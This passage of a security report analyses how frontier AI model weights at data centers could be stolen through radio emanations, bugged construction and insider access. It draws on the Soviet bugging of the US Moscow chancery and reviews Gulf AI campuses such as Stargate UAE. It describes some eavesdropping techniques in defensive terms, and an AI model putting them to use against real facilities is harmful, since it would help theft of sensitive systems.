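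For a few especially valuable racks, shielded enclosures may cost less than a large buffer. Thiergart and colleagues require them for the systems that hold the most sensitive models, in addition to shielding around the wider protected area. The enclosures still need filtered power and a way to remove heat without letting signals out.

The remaining option is to keep the weights somewhere else. The draft SL5 standard confines systems with direct access to the weights to "Weight Enclaves," each inside a single facility, while other research can run elsewhere on the protected network. A developer could likewise use a colocation building to prepare data, run less valuable models or store encrypted backups whose keys are kept elsewhere. It could not use the building to answer customers' requests with its best model, because the processors would need the weights.

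### When emanations are the harder route

An intruder who can get within 3 meters of a server may have much easier ways to steal from it. Guo and Tomlinson point to the baseboard management controller, a small processor that lets administrators control a server independently of its operating system. They also warn about insiders and tampered hardware. If tenants share processors as well as a building, one customer may find remnants of another's data in uncleared memory. A bribed technician with access to a server's management system might be able to copy a model exactly, while years of radio recordings might reveal only part of its structure.

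Most developers probably have weaknesses like these to fix first. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading AI labs were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, and noted that some weights were still on researchers' laptops. The estimate is informal and more than a year old, but a developer at that level would improve its security more by locking down management systems, encrypting stored weights and escorting technicians than by buying shielded racks.

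This argument weakens as the developer improves its other defenses. An attacker who uses a receiver in a rented rack avoids the risk that a bribed technician will confess or that an intrusion through a management controller will leave a record.

The developer should negotiate for control of adjacent rooms, the right to approve neighboring tenants and a separate power supply before signing the lease, when it has the most bargaining power. These terms also make theft and sabotage harder, so they can be worth paying for even if nobody ever tries to intercept emanations. If the landlord refuses all of them, the developer should keep its most valuable weights out of the building.

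## US embassy construction in high-threat countries as a precedent

An AI developer that dislikes its neighbors in a shared building can rent elsewhere, but American diplomats in Moscow have to handle secrets in a city whose government wants to read them. When the United States builds secure rooms in such places, it assumes that local laborers, suppliers and utilities may all be helping the host country's intelligence service. It adopted most of its rules for building these rooms after an expensive failure with its Moscow chancery, the embassy's main office building, which Soviet crews began in 1979 and American crews finished in 2000.

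### How Soviet crews bugged the Moscow chancery

In 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange sites for new embassies, and the United States got a lease on 10 acres in central Moscow. According to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *About the Embassy*, the two sides agreed on construction terms in December 1972. The Soviets would do the site work, foundation and structure with their own materials. They would also provide workers to install the building's other systems under American supervision, using materials the Americans chose. The Americans would do all the interior finishing on the top four of the eight floors.

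This plan assumed that Americans could build a secure room inside a shell built by someone else. A diplomat interviewed for ADST, an oral history archive, recalled a general feeling that the Americans would be protected if they built the sensitive rooms themselves. US intelligence agencies also thought they could neutralize any bugs they found.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987) compared the site with the one in Washington where Americans were building the new Soviet embassy:

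| | Soviet practice in Washington | American practice in Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Poured on site only | Precast parts that the Soviets made elsewhere with no American supervision |
| Materials | Full inspection before use, even if work had to stop | Looser inspection, with priority given to the schedule |
| Supervision | About 30 supervisors for 100 workers | 20 to 30 Navy construction sailors for 600 to 800 workers |
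| Drawings | Rooms labeled only "office area" | Almost every office identified by name |
| Badges | Strictly enforced | No effective system |

Using precast concrete was probably the worst of these mistakes, because inspectors can watch what goes into a wall poured on site but have to X-ray or break open a finished slab to see what is inside. The labeled drawings also showed the KGB, the Soviet security service, which rooms were worth bugging.

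The Senate committee dates the first warnings to 1979 in one passage and 1982 in another. But Soviet crews kept working until August 1985, when the Americans locked them out. The building was then about 65 percent complete.

Inspectors found listening devices throughout the structure. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012) reports that the builders had altered steel reinforcing bars to act as transmitters and buried a power source in a wall. They had also thrown loose diodes, wrenches and pipes into the concrete to confuse detectors. A common detector sends a radio signal into a wall and picks up the distorted signal that semiconductors return. A loose diode returns much the same signal as a working bug, so inspectors may have to dig out both to tell them apart.

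In December 1991 the head of the KGB gave the American ambassador plans showing how his agency had bugged the building. The ambassador replied that people would believe the KGB had disclosed three-quarters of the bugs and kept quiet about the rest. Even with the plans, the Americans could not prove that the building had no other bugs.

### Rebuilding the upper floors

The Senate committee recommended demolishing the Moscow embassy building in 1987. President Reagan later decided to rebuild everything above the basement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Decides to Raze Bugged Moscow Offices*. GAO's *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1990) put the State Department's estimate for a similar plan at $270 million and the alternatives at $222 million to $336 million. Congress did not fund the plan for 1991.

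James Schlesinger, a former secretary of defense, had suggested replacing only the top three floors. The State Department returned to the idea of a partial rebuild in 1991, proposing to remove one floor and add three secure ones, a plan an official called the "top hat" (Los Angeles Times, 1991). The department eventually removed everything above the sixth-floor slab and added four floors and a penthouse.

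Russia agreed in June 1992 to let Americans control the design and build with American materials. The architect and the builders held Top Secret clearances, and armed American guards escorted materials from Finland into Russia. Design began in January 1995, demolition in January 1997 and new construction that September. The State Department declared the building ready for occupation on 5 May 2000. Sensitive work takes place on the upper floors. The lower floors still contain Soviet concrete and are used for public functions and other low-security work.

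The chancery's original completion date was 1983, so it opened about 17 years late. The magazine gives a total cost of more than $370 million but doesn't explain the figure. GAO's *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1987) reports that the State Department had spent about $137 million on the whole complex, including housing, by March 1987. Congress then appropriated $240 million for the new chancery, bringing the total to about $377 million, so the magazine's figure probably includes the housing. The department's first estimate for the complex was $75 million to $100 million, according to GAO's *Overseas Construction* (1987).

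### Certification and security plans

Congress started to change the law while the chancery was still unfinished. Under *22 U.S.C. § 4853* (1986), the Secretary of State had 90 days to tighten security procedures for contractors and to make their access to embassy designs and blueprints subject to those procedures. A U.S. Code provision on bidding, as it stood in 2020, restricted who could compete for projects that involved technical security. It made an exception for countries whose laws prohibit American contractors on such projects, once the State Department had certified this to Congress and 30 days had passed. A host government could therefore still make it possible for local builders to compete by passing such a law.

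The main safeguard is the construction security certification in section 160 of a December 1987 law. Under the 2002 edition of the State Department's manual, officials consulted the Director of Central Intelligence about each project, then prepared a certification for Congress or an internal confirmation. The plan for each project had to cover documents, personnel and security procedures. The 1994 edition allowed a notice to proceed only after certification and made a site security manager directly responsible for the site's integrity.

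SCIFs abroad must also meet the specifications that implement ICD 705. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires the site security manager to write a construction security plan, and the accrediting official to approve it, before anyone awards a construction contract. If the SCIF is under an ambassador's authority, the State Department must also approve the plan, and work cannot start until the department issues any certification the 1987 law requires.

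The rules quoted here are from the 2020 edition of the specifications. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center issued version 1.5.1 in July 2021. Its cover memorandum is about spaces for allied personnel, so the rules on building abroad probably changed little. Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), an article by a property firm, reports that this version is still in force but that a revision is coming. It also reports that on 4 May 2026 the center withdrew a planning requirement that contractors had associated with 2028. The 2028 deadline that Fisher reported may therefore no longer apply to every facility.

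### Workers and materials

Under the specifications, generally only American citizens and firms may build SCIFs abroad. An accrediting official can allow foreign workers to build them on a military base, and the State Department's standards allow foreign workers on some embassy projects. But no project may use workers from a country with a critical technical threat rating on the Security Environment Threat List. If Russia has that rating, Russian laborers could not build a SCIF in Moscow today.

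Cleared Americans must do the finishing work, such as closing up walls and taping wallboard. Construction surveillance technicians watch any uncleared workers who do other jobs. These technicians hold Top Secret clearances and are trained in surveillance and the building trades. In Category III countries, where the technical threat is medium or low, they start when work begins on the SCIF. Outside embassies, they start when work begins on the main utilities, if that comes first. In Category I and II countries, where the threat is higher, they must start earlier if crews are building public or office areas next to the SCIF. At new sites outside embassies, someone must also observe uncleared crews whenever they fill a utility trench.

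The rules for materials depend partly on whether inspectors can check an item for hidden devices. Builders can buy some inspectable materials locally, with approval where required, and inspectors examine them before use. Items that inspectors cannot check usually come from the United States or another approved source by secure transport. If the courier loses sight of a shipment, or a container shows signs of tampering, builders may not use the materials in a SCIF. Cleared Americans guard approved materials in a locked storage area until installation.

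Buyers can also protect themselves by selecting materials at random. In Category I and II countries, cleared Americans may randomly select up to 25 percent of a building's general materials for use in the SCIF. In Category III countries, the limit is 35 percent. Inspectors can exceed these limits only if they can check each item.

For example, suppose a supplier hides a bug in one of 100 identical panels and the Americans choose 25 at random for the SCIF. The bug has a one-in-four chance of getting in. To have about a 95 percent chance of getting at least one bug into the room, the supplier would have to bug ten panels, which would give inspectors ten chances to find one.

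### Why shielding depends on an unaltered structure

The specifications require builders abroad to design TEMPEST countermeasures into the building from the start, so the CTTA has to review the plans before crews close the walls and bury the pipes.

An embassy also has little land to put between its equipment and eavesdroppers in place of shielding. If the 10-acre Moscow site were square, it would be about 200 meters wide, so its center would be only about 100 meters from ground that the host controlled. American engineers suspected that a nearby church was being used to help operate the chancery's bugs. The Congressional Research Service's *Diplomatic Security, Embassy Construction, and the Role of Congress* describes a 1999 law that requires new diplomatic facilities to stand at least 100 feet from the perimeter. Congress passed the law after terrorists bombed two embassies in Africa, but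 the 30-meter setback also weakens emanations a little.

One wall design in the SCIF specifications can include a layer of foil between plywood and wallboard, where nobody can see it once the wall is finished. By the rule of thumb used earlier for openings in colocation cages, a gap 15 centimeters long lets a 1 GHz signal through with almost no reduction. A dishonest worker could therefore weaken the shield by cutting the foil with a knife. This helps explain why finishing work requires cleared workers even where foreigners can do some of the general construction.

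Testing the finished room should reveal a large gap in the foil, but it may not reveal a receiver hidden inside the foil. A receiver 1 meter from a computer gets a signal about 40 dB stronger than one 100 meters away, even without a shield between the computer and the distant receiver. The attacker still has to retrieve the recordings, perhaps by sending them along an altered reinforcing bar that passes through the shield or by having a repair worker carry them out.

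Keeping a building free of listening devices does not protect against tampered equipment brought into it. In 1984 the United States discovered that typewriters in its existing Moscow embassy contained devices that transmitted some of the embassy's communications to the Soviets. The State Department responded by securing the purchase, transport, storage, installation and repair of office equipment. An AI developer would need the same controls for its servers, because shielding the data hall would not stop a device hidden in a server from sending data out through a cable.

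### What an AI developer could copy

A developer can follow the same planning sequence without any special legal status. Before it signs a construction contract, it can have a radio engineer review the site and design, write a security plan, and decide who may enter and where materials will come from. It can also leave the purpose of each room off the drawings it sends to bidders. If it waits until the structure is built, it may have to choose, as the State Department did, between demolishing the building and keeping one it doesn't trust.

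Random selection should work well for the cable trays, wall panels and pipes that a data center buys in bulk. A developer with several projects could order identical materials for all of them and decide at the last minute which batch goes to the riskiest country. Random selection works less well for a large transformer or chiller, because the supplier may build it to order and know where it is going. Servers are hard to inspect, so the developer should control them from the factory to the data hall and treat any unexplained gap in custody as a reason not to install them.

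The developer can also put its most sensitive work at the center, with offices, storage and less valuable computing around it. This is harder than in an embassy, where the secrets can fit in a few rooms, because a large AI model in heavy use may have copies of its weights on servers throughout a hall. A small secure core could hold stored copies of the weights, but the processors that run the model would need the same protection. Putting a few trusted floors on top of an untrusted building, as the US did with the chancery, would not be enough if the valuable model also ran on the floors below.

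### Diplomatic inviolability

An embassy has legal protection that a company does not. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations keeps the host country's police out of an American embassy, just as it would shield a receiver in a hostile embassy from the local police. The Americans can search visitors and remove suspicious equipment from their own grounds, so the compound is inspectable space even in a hostile country. The convention also forbids the host to open diplomatic bags, which helps an embassy bring in sensitive items without giving customs officers a chance to tamper with them.

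A commercial data center is normally subject to the host country's ordinary laws. Police can enter it with whatever authority those laws require, customs officers can open its servers, and its private guards have only the powers the host allows. The company's fenced land is therefore not inspectable space if the host government is the likely eavesdropper. The host could grant special protection by agreement, but the company would still depend on the host to honor it.

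Inviolability also has limits. It did not keep bugs out of Soviet-supplied concrete, and a host government can stop a project without entering the site. ENR, an engineering news outlet, reports that Turkmenistan halted work on an American embassy office building in July 2016, after the United States had spent $26 million on it. The building violated a local rule on how far buildings must stand from the road. A host government could use the same kind of rule against a data center whose owner refused it access.

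### Cleared workers at data center scale

The Soviets in Washington used about one supervisor for every three workers. At that ratio, a large AI campus with 2,000 construction workers would need about 600 supervisors. The American ratio in Moscow, between one to 20 and one to 40, would require only 50 to 100, but it failed badly. Neither ratio is a standard, because American rules let the site security manager set the number of escorts for each project. Still, the ratios show that watching every worker would be much harder on an AI campus than on a few embassy floors.

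The developer could reduce the number by reserving cleared or carefully vetted crews for the halls that will run its best model. The problem would continue after construction, because technicians have to replace failed servers and cooling parts for as long as the hall runs. A private company also cannot issue Top Secret clearances, and its own background checks would be weaker, especially for workers whose families live under the host government.

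People with security clearances can still become traitors. In December 1986, Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard at the Moscow embassy, revealed that he had helped the KGB get access to classified material. The Senate committee concluded that the Soviets could compromise the whole embassy by recruiting very few people, because its alarm system depended heavily on individual guards. A data center should therefore require two people from different teams for the most sensitive work, even if both are cleared.

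### Power and cooling

An embassy can run its most important equipment on its own generators if it distrusts the local grid. A large diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour. An embassy using 1 megawatt would burn about 6,000 liters a day, so a tanker truck carrying 30,000 liters would last five days. A 300-megawatt data center would burn about 1.8 million liters, or 60 truckloads, a day.

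A developer would more likely use gas turbines or a grid connection, but the fuel or electricity would usually cross land that the host controls. Many cooling systems also need a steady outside water supply. The host could cut off any of these supplies to put pressure on the developer. It could also attach sensors to the power lines beyond the fence, where the developer would have no right to look for them. Filters and nonconductive pipe sections can limit what those sensors pick up, but the data center would still depend on supplies that the host could cut off.

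Even an embassy is not fully independent. Power failures often forced the teams that searched the Moscow chancery for bugs to work in the dark. The failures slowed the search, but a long one at a commercial data center would stop the business.

### Cost and construction time

GAO found that security-related items made up most of the $270 million estimate, so security at least doubled the price of the building. Security's share of the cost is a better basis for comparison than cost per square meter, because most of the money in an AI data center goes into chips, power and cooling. GAO's 1990 fact sheet and the embassy's history also do not give the chancery's floor area, which is needed to calculate a cost per square meter.

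Security would probably add a smaller percentage to the total cost of an AI data center than to that of an embassy, because securing the building does not raise the price of the chips inside. The amount could still be very large. GAO's *State Department* (1991) found that costs had risen by an average of 21 percent across 57 projects in the department's embassy security construction program. The same percentage of a hypothetical $5 billion campus would be about $1 billion. Poor estimates and trouble acquiring sites also contributed to the embassy increases, so security accounted for only part of them.

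The delays could be harder for a developer to accept. More than half of those 57 projects were over a year late. The Moscow rebuild took more than five years from the start of design to occupation, even though Russia had consented and the old foundation was in place. Ordinary secure space for American contractors usually takes 12 to 24 months or longer to plan, build and accredit, according to Cushman & Wakefield, which sells property services to such contractors.

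Chipmakers usually release a new generation of AI processors every year or two, so a data hall that took five years to build would need a design flexible enough for chips that did not exist when work began. Meanwhile, the developer's competitors might have trained several new models. The US government can justify the wait for an embassy because the embassy has to operate in the host country's capital and may use the building for half a century. An AI developer can usually run its most valuable model in another country, so it would have to show that a hostile location was worth the extra cost and the delay.

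## AI campuses in the Gulf and other foreign states

AI developers are already choosing foreign sites, above all in the Gulf, where governments offer land, electricity and investment. In both the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, the company behind the largest projects belongs to the state or answers to a senior official. Both countries are American partners, so neither compares with Soviet Moscow, but the government that would have to search for eavesdroppers might itself want to eavesdrop.

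### The Abu Dhabi campus and the war with Iran

The biggest project is the UAE-US AI Campus, whose backers planned 5 gigawatts of capacity on 26 square kilometers of desert in Abu Dhabi. At full size, it could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The first phase, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, has been under construction since 2025.

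The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE are due to start in 2026. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reports that they are almost finished. An industry study described in Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* projects that they will come online in the last quarter of the year, with another 250 megawatts each quarter after that. The UAE's 26 operating data centers have a total capacity of about 476 megawatts.

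The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. When the partners announced Stargate UAE in May 2025, they said G42 would build it and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Press reports do not name the landowner.

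The war with Iran has already changed the plan. American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran began in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March, these attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its location on a map. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

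Sources told Reuters that the UAE will now probably spread the later phases across the country and may put some halls underground or inside mountains. The first phase will stay where it is, with more protection against air attack. G42 says work is progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*).

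Some of these defenses would make eavesdropping easier. If the original campus were square, its center would be about 2.5 kilometers from the fence. If the same area were split into ten square sites, the center of each would be about 800 meters from its fence, and a site squeezed into an industrial zone might have far less distance. Rock should weaken radio signals much more than an ordinary wall, but an underground hall still needs power cables and cooling pipes. The crews who dig and line it would also have months to hide something in the structure.

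Air defenses are a less obvious problem. Reuters reports that the redesign includes interceptors and electronic jamming equipment. The soldiers who operate them would have a legitimate reason to keep antennas and receivers near the halls. A jammer is also a powerful transmitter and could rebroadcast stray signals from the servers. The operator should ask that the jammers and their crews stay several hundred meters from any hall that runs a valuable model.

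A hall damaged by a missile would also need emergency repairs. Outside crews would have to open walls and replace cables quickly, possibly while nearby servers were still running. The blast itself could crack shielding that had passed its tests. The operator would need to search and retest the hall before putting valuable weights back into it.

### Humain's campus at Oxagon

Humain, Saudi Arabia's main AI company, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. In September 2026 Humain and its partner DataVolt began building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon on the Red Sea coast, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). No part of the new campus is running yet. Oxagon is part of Neom, a development that the same fund owns.

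The arrangement resembles a colocation building. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reports that DataVolt will own and operate the site, and that the cloud company Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement for half of the first 100 megawatts, starting in late 2027. Nebius rents computing to its own customers, so a developer using its machines could be three contracts away from whoever controls the neighboring hall, and would have to negotiate inspection rights through all of them.

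Humain also plans up to 84 megawatts of Nvidia systems in Saudi Arabia, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). That customer has the most to gain from asking about neighbors now, since its equipment is not due before mid-2027.

### Two sites in lower-threat countries

In July 2025 OpenAI announced a 230-megawatt campus outside Narvik in northern Norway. Nscale, a British computing company, would build the campus and own it jointly with Aker, a Norwegian industrial group. That September, Microsoft also agreed to rent capacity there. In Japan, SoftBank agreed in March 2025 to buy part of a former Sharp display factory in Sakai, near Osaka, and turn it into a 150-megawatt AI data center that it would own and run. Each project was due to start operating in 2026.

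The Sakai property covers about 45 hectares. If it were square, its center would be about 335 meters from the edge. Abu Dhabi offers several times that distance. Sakai is also in an industrial district, and someone else designed the building for another purpose. A reviewer might still prefer Sakai, because SoftBank controls the land and because the police who would deal with a suspicious neighbor answer to a government that has been a US treaty ally for decades.

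Near Narvik, a busy port, the most likely eavesdropper is a third country, perhaps using a receiver on a cargo ship. Norwegian police could board that ship and would have strong reason to. The US threat ratings for Norway and Japan are also secret, so calling either country lower-threat is a presumption based on its alliance. Neither alliance proves that the host would not want a copy of a frontier model.

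### Chip approvals and their published conditions

The US government influences the Gulf projects mainly through its control of chip exports. In November 2025 it let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but does not list them. It adds that the department's export control bureau, BIS, will monitor compliance.

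The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) supports the exports, arguing that the United States needs Gulf data centers to stay ahead of China in total computing power. But it also urges the department to publish the requirements, which it calls a "vague mandate".

In July 2026 BIS went much further for the UAE. Under the final rule in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), these recipients can get advanced AI chips there without a license:

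- UAE government agencies, though not state-owned corporations or government contractors.
- G42 and its affiliate Core42, until 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Anyone else needs a license or a place on the list. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide on each request to join the list, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. They consider US security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's compliance record. The UAE therefore still faces a restriction that Norway and Japan do not. BIS has a worldwide license requirement for the most advanced chips, but currently enforces it only for certain countries and for companies with headquarters or parents in others, such as China. Saudi Arabia did not get the UAE's new status,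 according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*.

The rule is mainly meant to keep chips from reaching the wrong buyer. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE and requires exporters to keep records. But the rule sets no conditions for the data centers themselves, such as who may build them, how far they must be from their neighbors or who may enter. Neither the rule nor the November 2025 statement mentions compromising emanations. The unpublished requirements might, but the department's public description doesn't suggest that they do.

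A license exception allows the listed American companies to bring in thermal imaging cameras and similar equipment for their data centers, and guards could use these to watch the surrounding desert at night.

BIS expects G42 and Core42 either to become American companies by April 2027 or to apply again. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to be mostly owned by American investors, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. American courts and regulators would then have more power over G42's managers and records. But the data halls would remain in Abu Dhabi, where Emirati police decide whether to search neighboring land.

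### Reviewing the Abu Dhabi site

If a CTTA reviewed Stargate UAE as though the weights in it were US government secrets, the result would depend mostly on physical control.

The Emirati state has the legal power to search or remove a neighbor. Police generally need a public prosecutor's permission to search a home under the country's 2022 criminal procedure law, though the state security service probably has wider powers. OpenAI or Oracle could report a suspicious van or warehouse but could not insist on a search. The US and Emirati governments do not seem to have published any agreement that lets Americans search land outside the data halls.

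The inspectable space therefore depends on whether the reviewer trusts the host. If the reviewer counts Emirati guards and police as protectors, the space could extend 2.5 kilometers from a hall in the middle of the campus. If the reviewer treats the host as a possible eavesdropper, the space ends where American control ends, perhaps 25 meters from the servers. In the earlier estimate for a single server emitting at the FCC limit, the signal would be about 20 dB below thermal noise at 2.5 kilometers and about 20 dB above it at 25 meters.

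Known foreign premises are reassuringly far from Al Dhafra. Foreign embassies are in the city of Abu Dhabi, roughly 30 kilometers from the base, and a radio signal is about 44 dB weaker at that distance than at 200 meters. Al Bayan reports that China's Alibaba opened a second data center in Dubai in October 2025, but Dubai is more than 100 kilometers from the base. China's state shipping company COSCO runs a container terminal at Khalifa Port, about 60 kilometers from the base. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that construction at the port had stopped after US officials warned the UAE that China was secretly building a military facility there.

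The port case is a reason to look beyond embassies, because a commercial site can conceal government work. A campus of this size will attract suppliers' yards, workers' housing and repair shops, and a company with hidden owners could rent one of them. If the UAE disperses the later phases, the CTTA would have to measure every distance again for each new location.

The host country's intelligence services could get much closer than any embassy. In 2021 three former members of the US intelligence community and military agreed to pay about $1.7 million to resolve US criminal charges over hacking for a UAE company. Their work involved computers and phones, not intercepting emanations, but it shows that Emirati organizations can hire American-trained specialists. An Emirati service might not need a receiver outside the halls, since the UAE's national security adviser controls the company that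 is building them. There is no public evidence that G42 or any Emirati agency has tried to intercept emanations from AI servers.

Host officials also expect a role in designing the protection. In November 2026 the UAE government's head of cybersecurity, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, said that data centers must be secured "as sovereign assets from the first design drawing", including their substations, cable routes and vendors with remote access (Khaleej Times, *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach*, 2026). This is good advice for defending against Iran, but following it could also give the host's security staff the kind of detailed drawings that helped the KGB in Moscow.

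G42's builders have nearly finished the first halls, and no public report describes American supervision of the work. Reviewers can no longer watch what goes into those walls, so they can only search and test them. The later halls are still open to negotiation. Because the UAE is already redrawing the master plan, American operators could ask now for plastic sections in the cooling pipes, their own crews for the finishing work, and a choice of where the most valuable racks will stand.

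The sensitivity of the site depends on which models OpenAI runs there. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says Stargate UAE will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models. If those models run on site, the processors there will need the full weights. OpenAI could instead run smaller models locally and send the hardest requests to the United States. OpenAI does not seem to have said publicly which it will do, so a reviewer should assume that frontier weights will be present.

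Humain's plans work out at about 300 to 430 GPUs per megawatt, depending on the generation of chip, so 200 megawatts would power roughly 60,000 to 86,000 GPUs. Many of them would hold copies of the same few models, so an eavesdropper would need only one badly placed rack. The weights may lose much of their value within a year or two as better models appear, sooner than a diplomatic secret would, but newer models will keep replacing them in the same halls.

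The servers, like those in American data halls, have no emanation ratings. Under the new license exemption, no official has to approve each shipment to the listed companies in advance either, so OpenAI and Oracle should keep their own unbroken record of who handled the servers between the factory and the rack.

### How the result depends on the country's rating

The UAE's threat rating is not public. The country's new export status is a poor guide to that rating, because export status reflects which goods Washington is willing to sell to a military partner. A friendly country with capable intelligence services could have both a favorable export status and a high threat rating.

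| If officials rate the UAE | For a US agency using the site | For a developer with frontier weights |
|---|---|---|
| High | A review is required even for unclassified work | Treat the host as a likely eavesdropper. Keep the best weights elsewhere, or shield the halls and control their construction |
| Medium | No countermeasures allowed if all the work is unclassified | The ban does not bind a company. Test just outside the halls and on the power lines, then filter or shield wherever usable signals appear |
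| Low | Embassies 30 kilometers away would not trigger a review of Secret work | Count the guarded campus as inspectable space and take the inexpensive measures suited to a large American site |

All three rows describe the same site. The developer can rely on Emirati guards and several hundred meters of desert for protection if the rating is low, but both are security risks if it is high.

A developer who cannot see the rating should probably plan for a medium one. Planning for a low rating would save money on tests and filters but put at risk a model that cost billions of dollars. Planning for a high rating would mean a shielded hall and a vetted workforce, which would cost more than serving smaller models from Abu Dhabi and keeping the best one at home.

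### What a data embassy would add

A data embassy is a data center, or part of one, that the host country agrees to treat somewhat like a diplomatic mission. Estonia set up the first one in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement to hold backup copies of government records. Luxembourg provides the building, but its officials may not enter the Estonian area without Estonia's consent.

Gulf governments have proposed something similar for AI. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law with three kinds of hub. One would serve only a foreign government. The other two would let commercial operators host customers' data under a foreign country's laws. The UAE and France also mentioned "virtual data embassies" in a framework they agreed on in February 2025.

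For emanations, the important part of the agreement is the ground it covers. A promise that American law governs the data does not stop someone from recording signals across the road. Inviolable premises like an embassy's are more useful, but the inspectable space extends only to the outside wall of the hall if the protected area ends there.

The remedy would take up little of the host's land. A hall 200 meters square with 100 meters of protected ground on every side needs about 16 hectares, which is less than 1 percent of the original Abu Dhabi campus. The agreement could let American guards search vehicles and remove equipment on the protected ground. It should also cover the nearest substation and the first stretch of each pipe.

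A company could not obtain this on its own. Estonia's arrangement is between two states, so the US government would probably have to sign for an American developer and decide how much responsibility to accept for a private building. The UAE might also object to losing control of what its officials call a sovereign asset. Even a well-drafted agreement would not stop the host from listening from just outside the strip, so a site with a high rating would still need shielding.

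### The dispute over frontier models in the Gulf

Supporters of the Gulf projects point first to who will run them. When the UAE campus was announced, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would operate the data centers. Microsoft and G42 had already backed their 2024 partnership with a binding security agreement developed with the US and UAE governments. American operators can control the racks, choose the technicians and refuse to load a model they consider too valuable. They have much less control over the power supply and the land outside.

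Audits also help less with emanations than with smuggling. An inspector can check serial numbers against shipping records to see whether any of 35,000 chips are missing, but could miss a sensor clipped to a cable behind a distribution panel and would have no reason to visit a rented workshop beyond the fence.

The alliance is a stronger argument. According to the Hindustan Times article, the UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran and intercepted hundreds of missiles, and an American official said this had shown the White House that the UAE was a reliable ally. After the US approved the chip exports in November 2025, the UAE's ambassador spoke of a "trusted and enduring partnership", according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025). The UAE would also have a lot to lose if it were caught stealing a model, because Washington could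 cut off the chips. But that threat deters only if someone would notice the theft, which is unlikely with passive interception.

Critics worry most about China. Earlier US administrations feared that advanced chip technology would leak there through the UAE. Reuters reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology. Alibaba opened its second Dubai data center about five months after the US and the UAE announced their AI deal. This may be consistent with the pledge, but outsiders cannot check because its detailed terms do not seem to be public.

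The other objection concerns the Trump family's finances. Days before President Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoun and others agreed to invest $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the family had recently started. Democrats call the deal a major conflict of interest, and the White House denies that there is any conflict. The deal matters for security because Trump's administration decides how strictly to enforce requirements that it has not published.

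Developers have a similar problem, because a company that wants its host's money may be reluctant to demand the right to search the host's land. OpenAI has signed new agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, sovereign investors and energy companies, and Gulf funds are reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026).

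The case for building AI data centers in the Gulf is stronger than the case for keeping the best model weights there. The Middle East Institute's argument is about total computing power, and a data center that serves smaller models also adds to that total. Critics have shown that the host state has the opportunity to eavesdrop and possibly a motive, but not that the signals outside these data centers are worth recording.

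Engineers could test for leaks by recording signals around the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus while an expendable model runs there, before OpenAI loads its most valuable one. If they found a signal pattern that changed with the model, OpenAI should keep its frontier weights out of Abu Dhabi until the operators had fixed the leak or gained control of the area it reached. A clean result would make the host's intentions matter less, but the operators would have to repeat the test whenever they installed a new generation of chips.

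## Extending the review to commercial sites with unclassified weights

If OpenAI wanted a TEMPEST review of its data halls in Abu Dhabi or a campus in Texas, no US official would be required to conduct one. The review system covers national security systems, and only a government employee can serve as a Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority (CTTA). Some security guidance for AI companies now calls for protection against emanations, but the most demanding document requires shielding everywhere, with no prior assessment of whether a site needs it.

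### The gap in federal law

Senator Wyden's office asked the Congressional Research Service which powers the government could use to make equipment manufacturers deal with emanations. Jaikaran and Benson found no federal statute aimed at emanations from consumer goods or from equipment manufacturing in general, but they found two agencies with partial powers.

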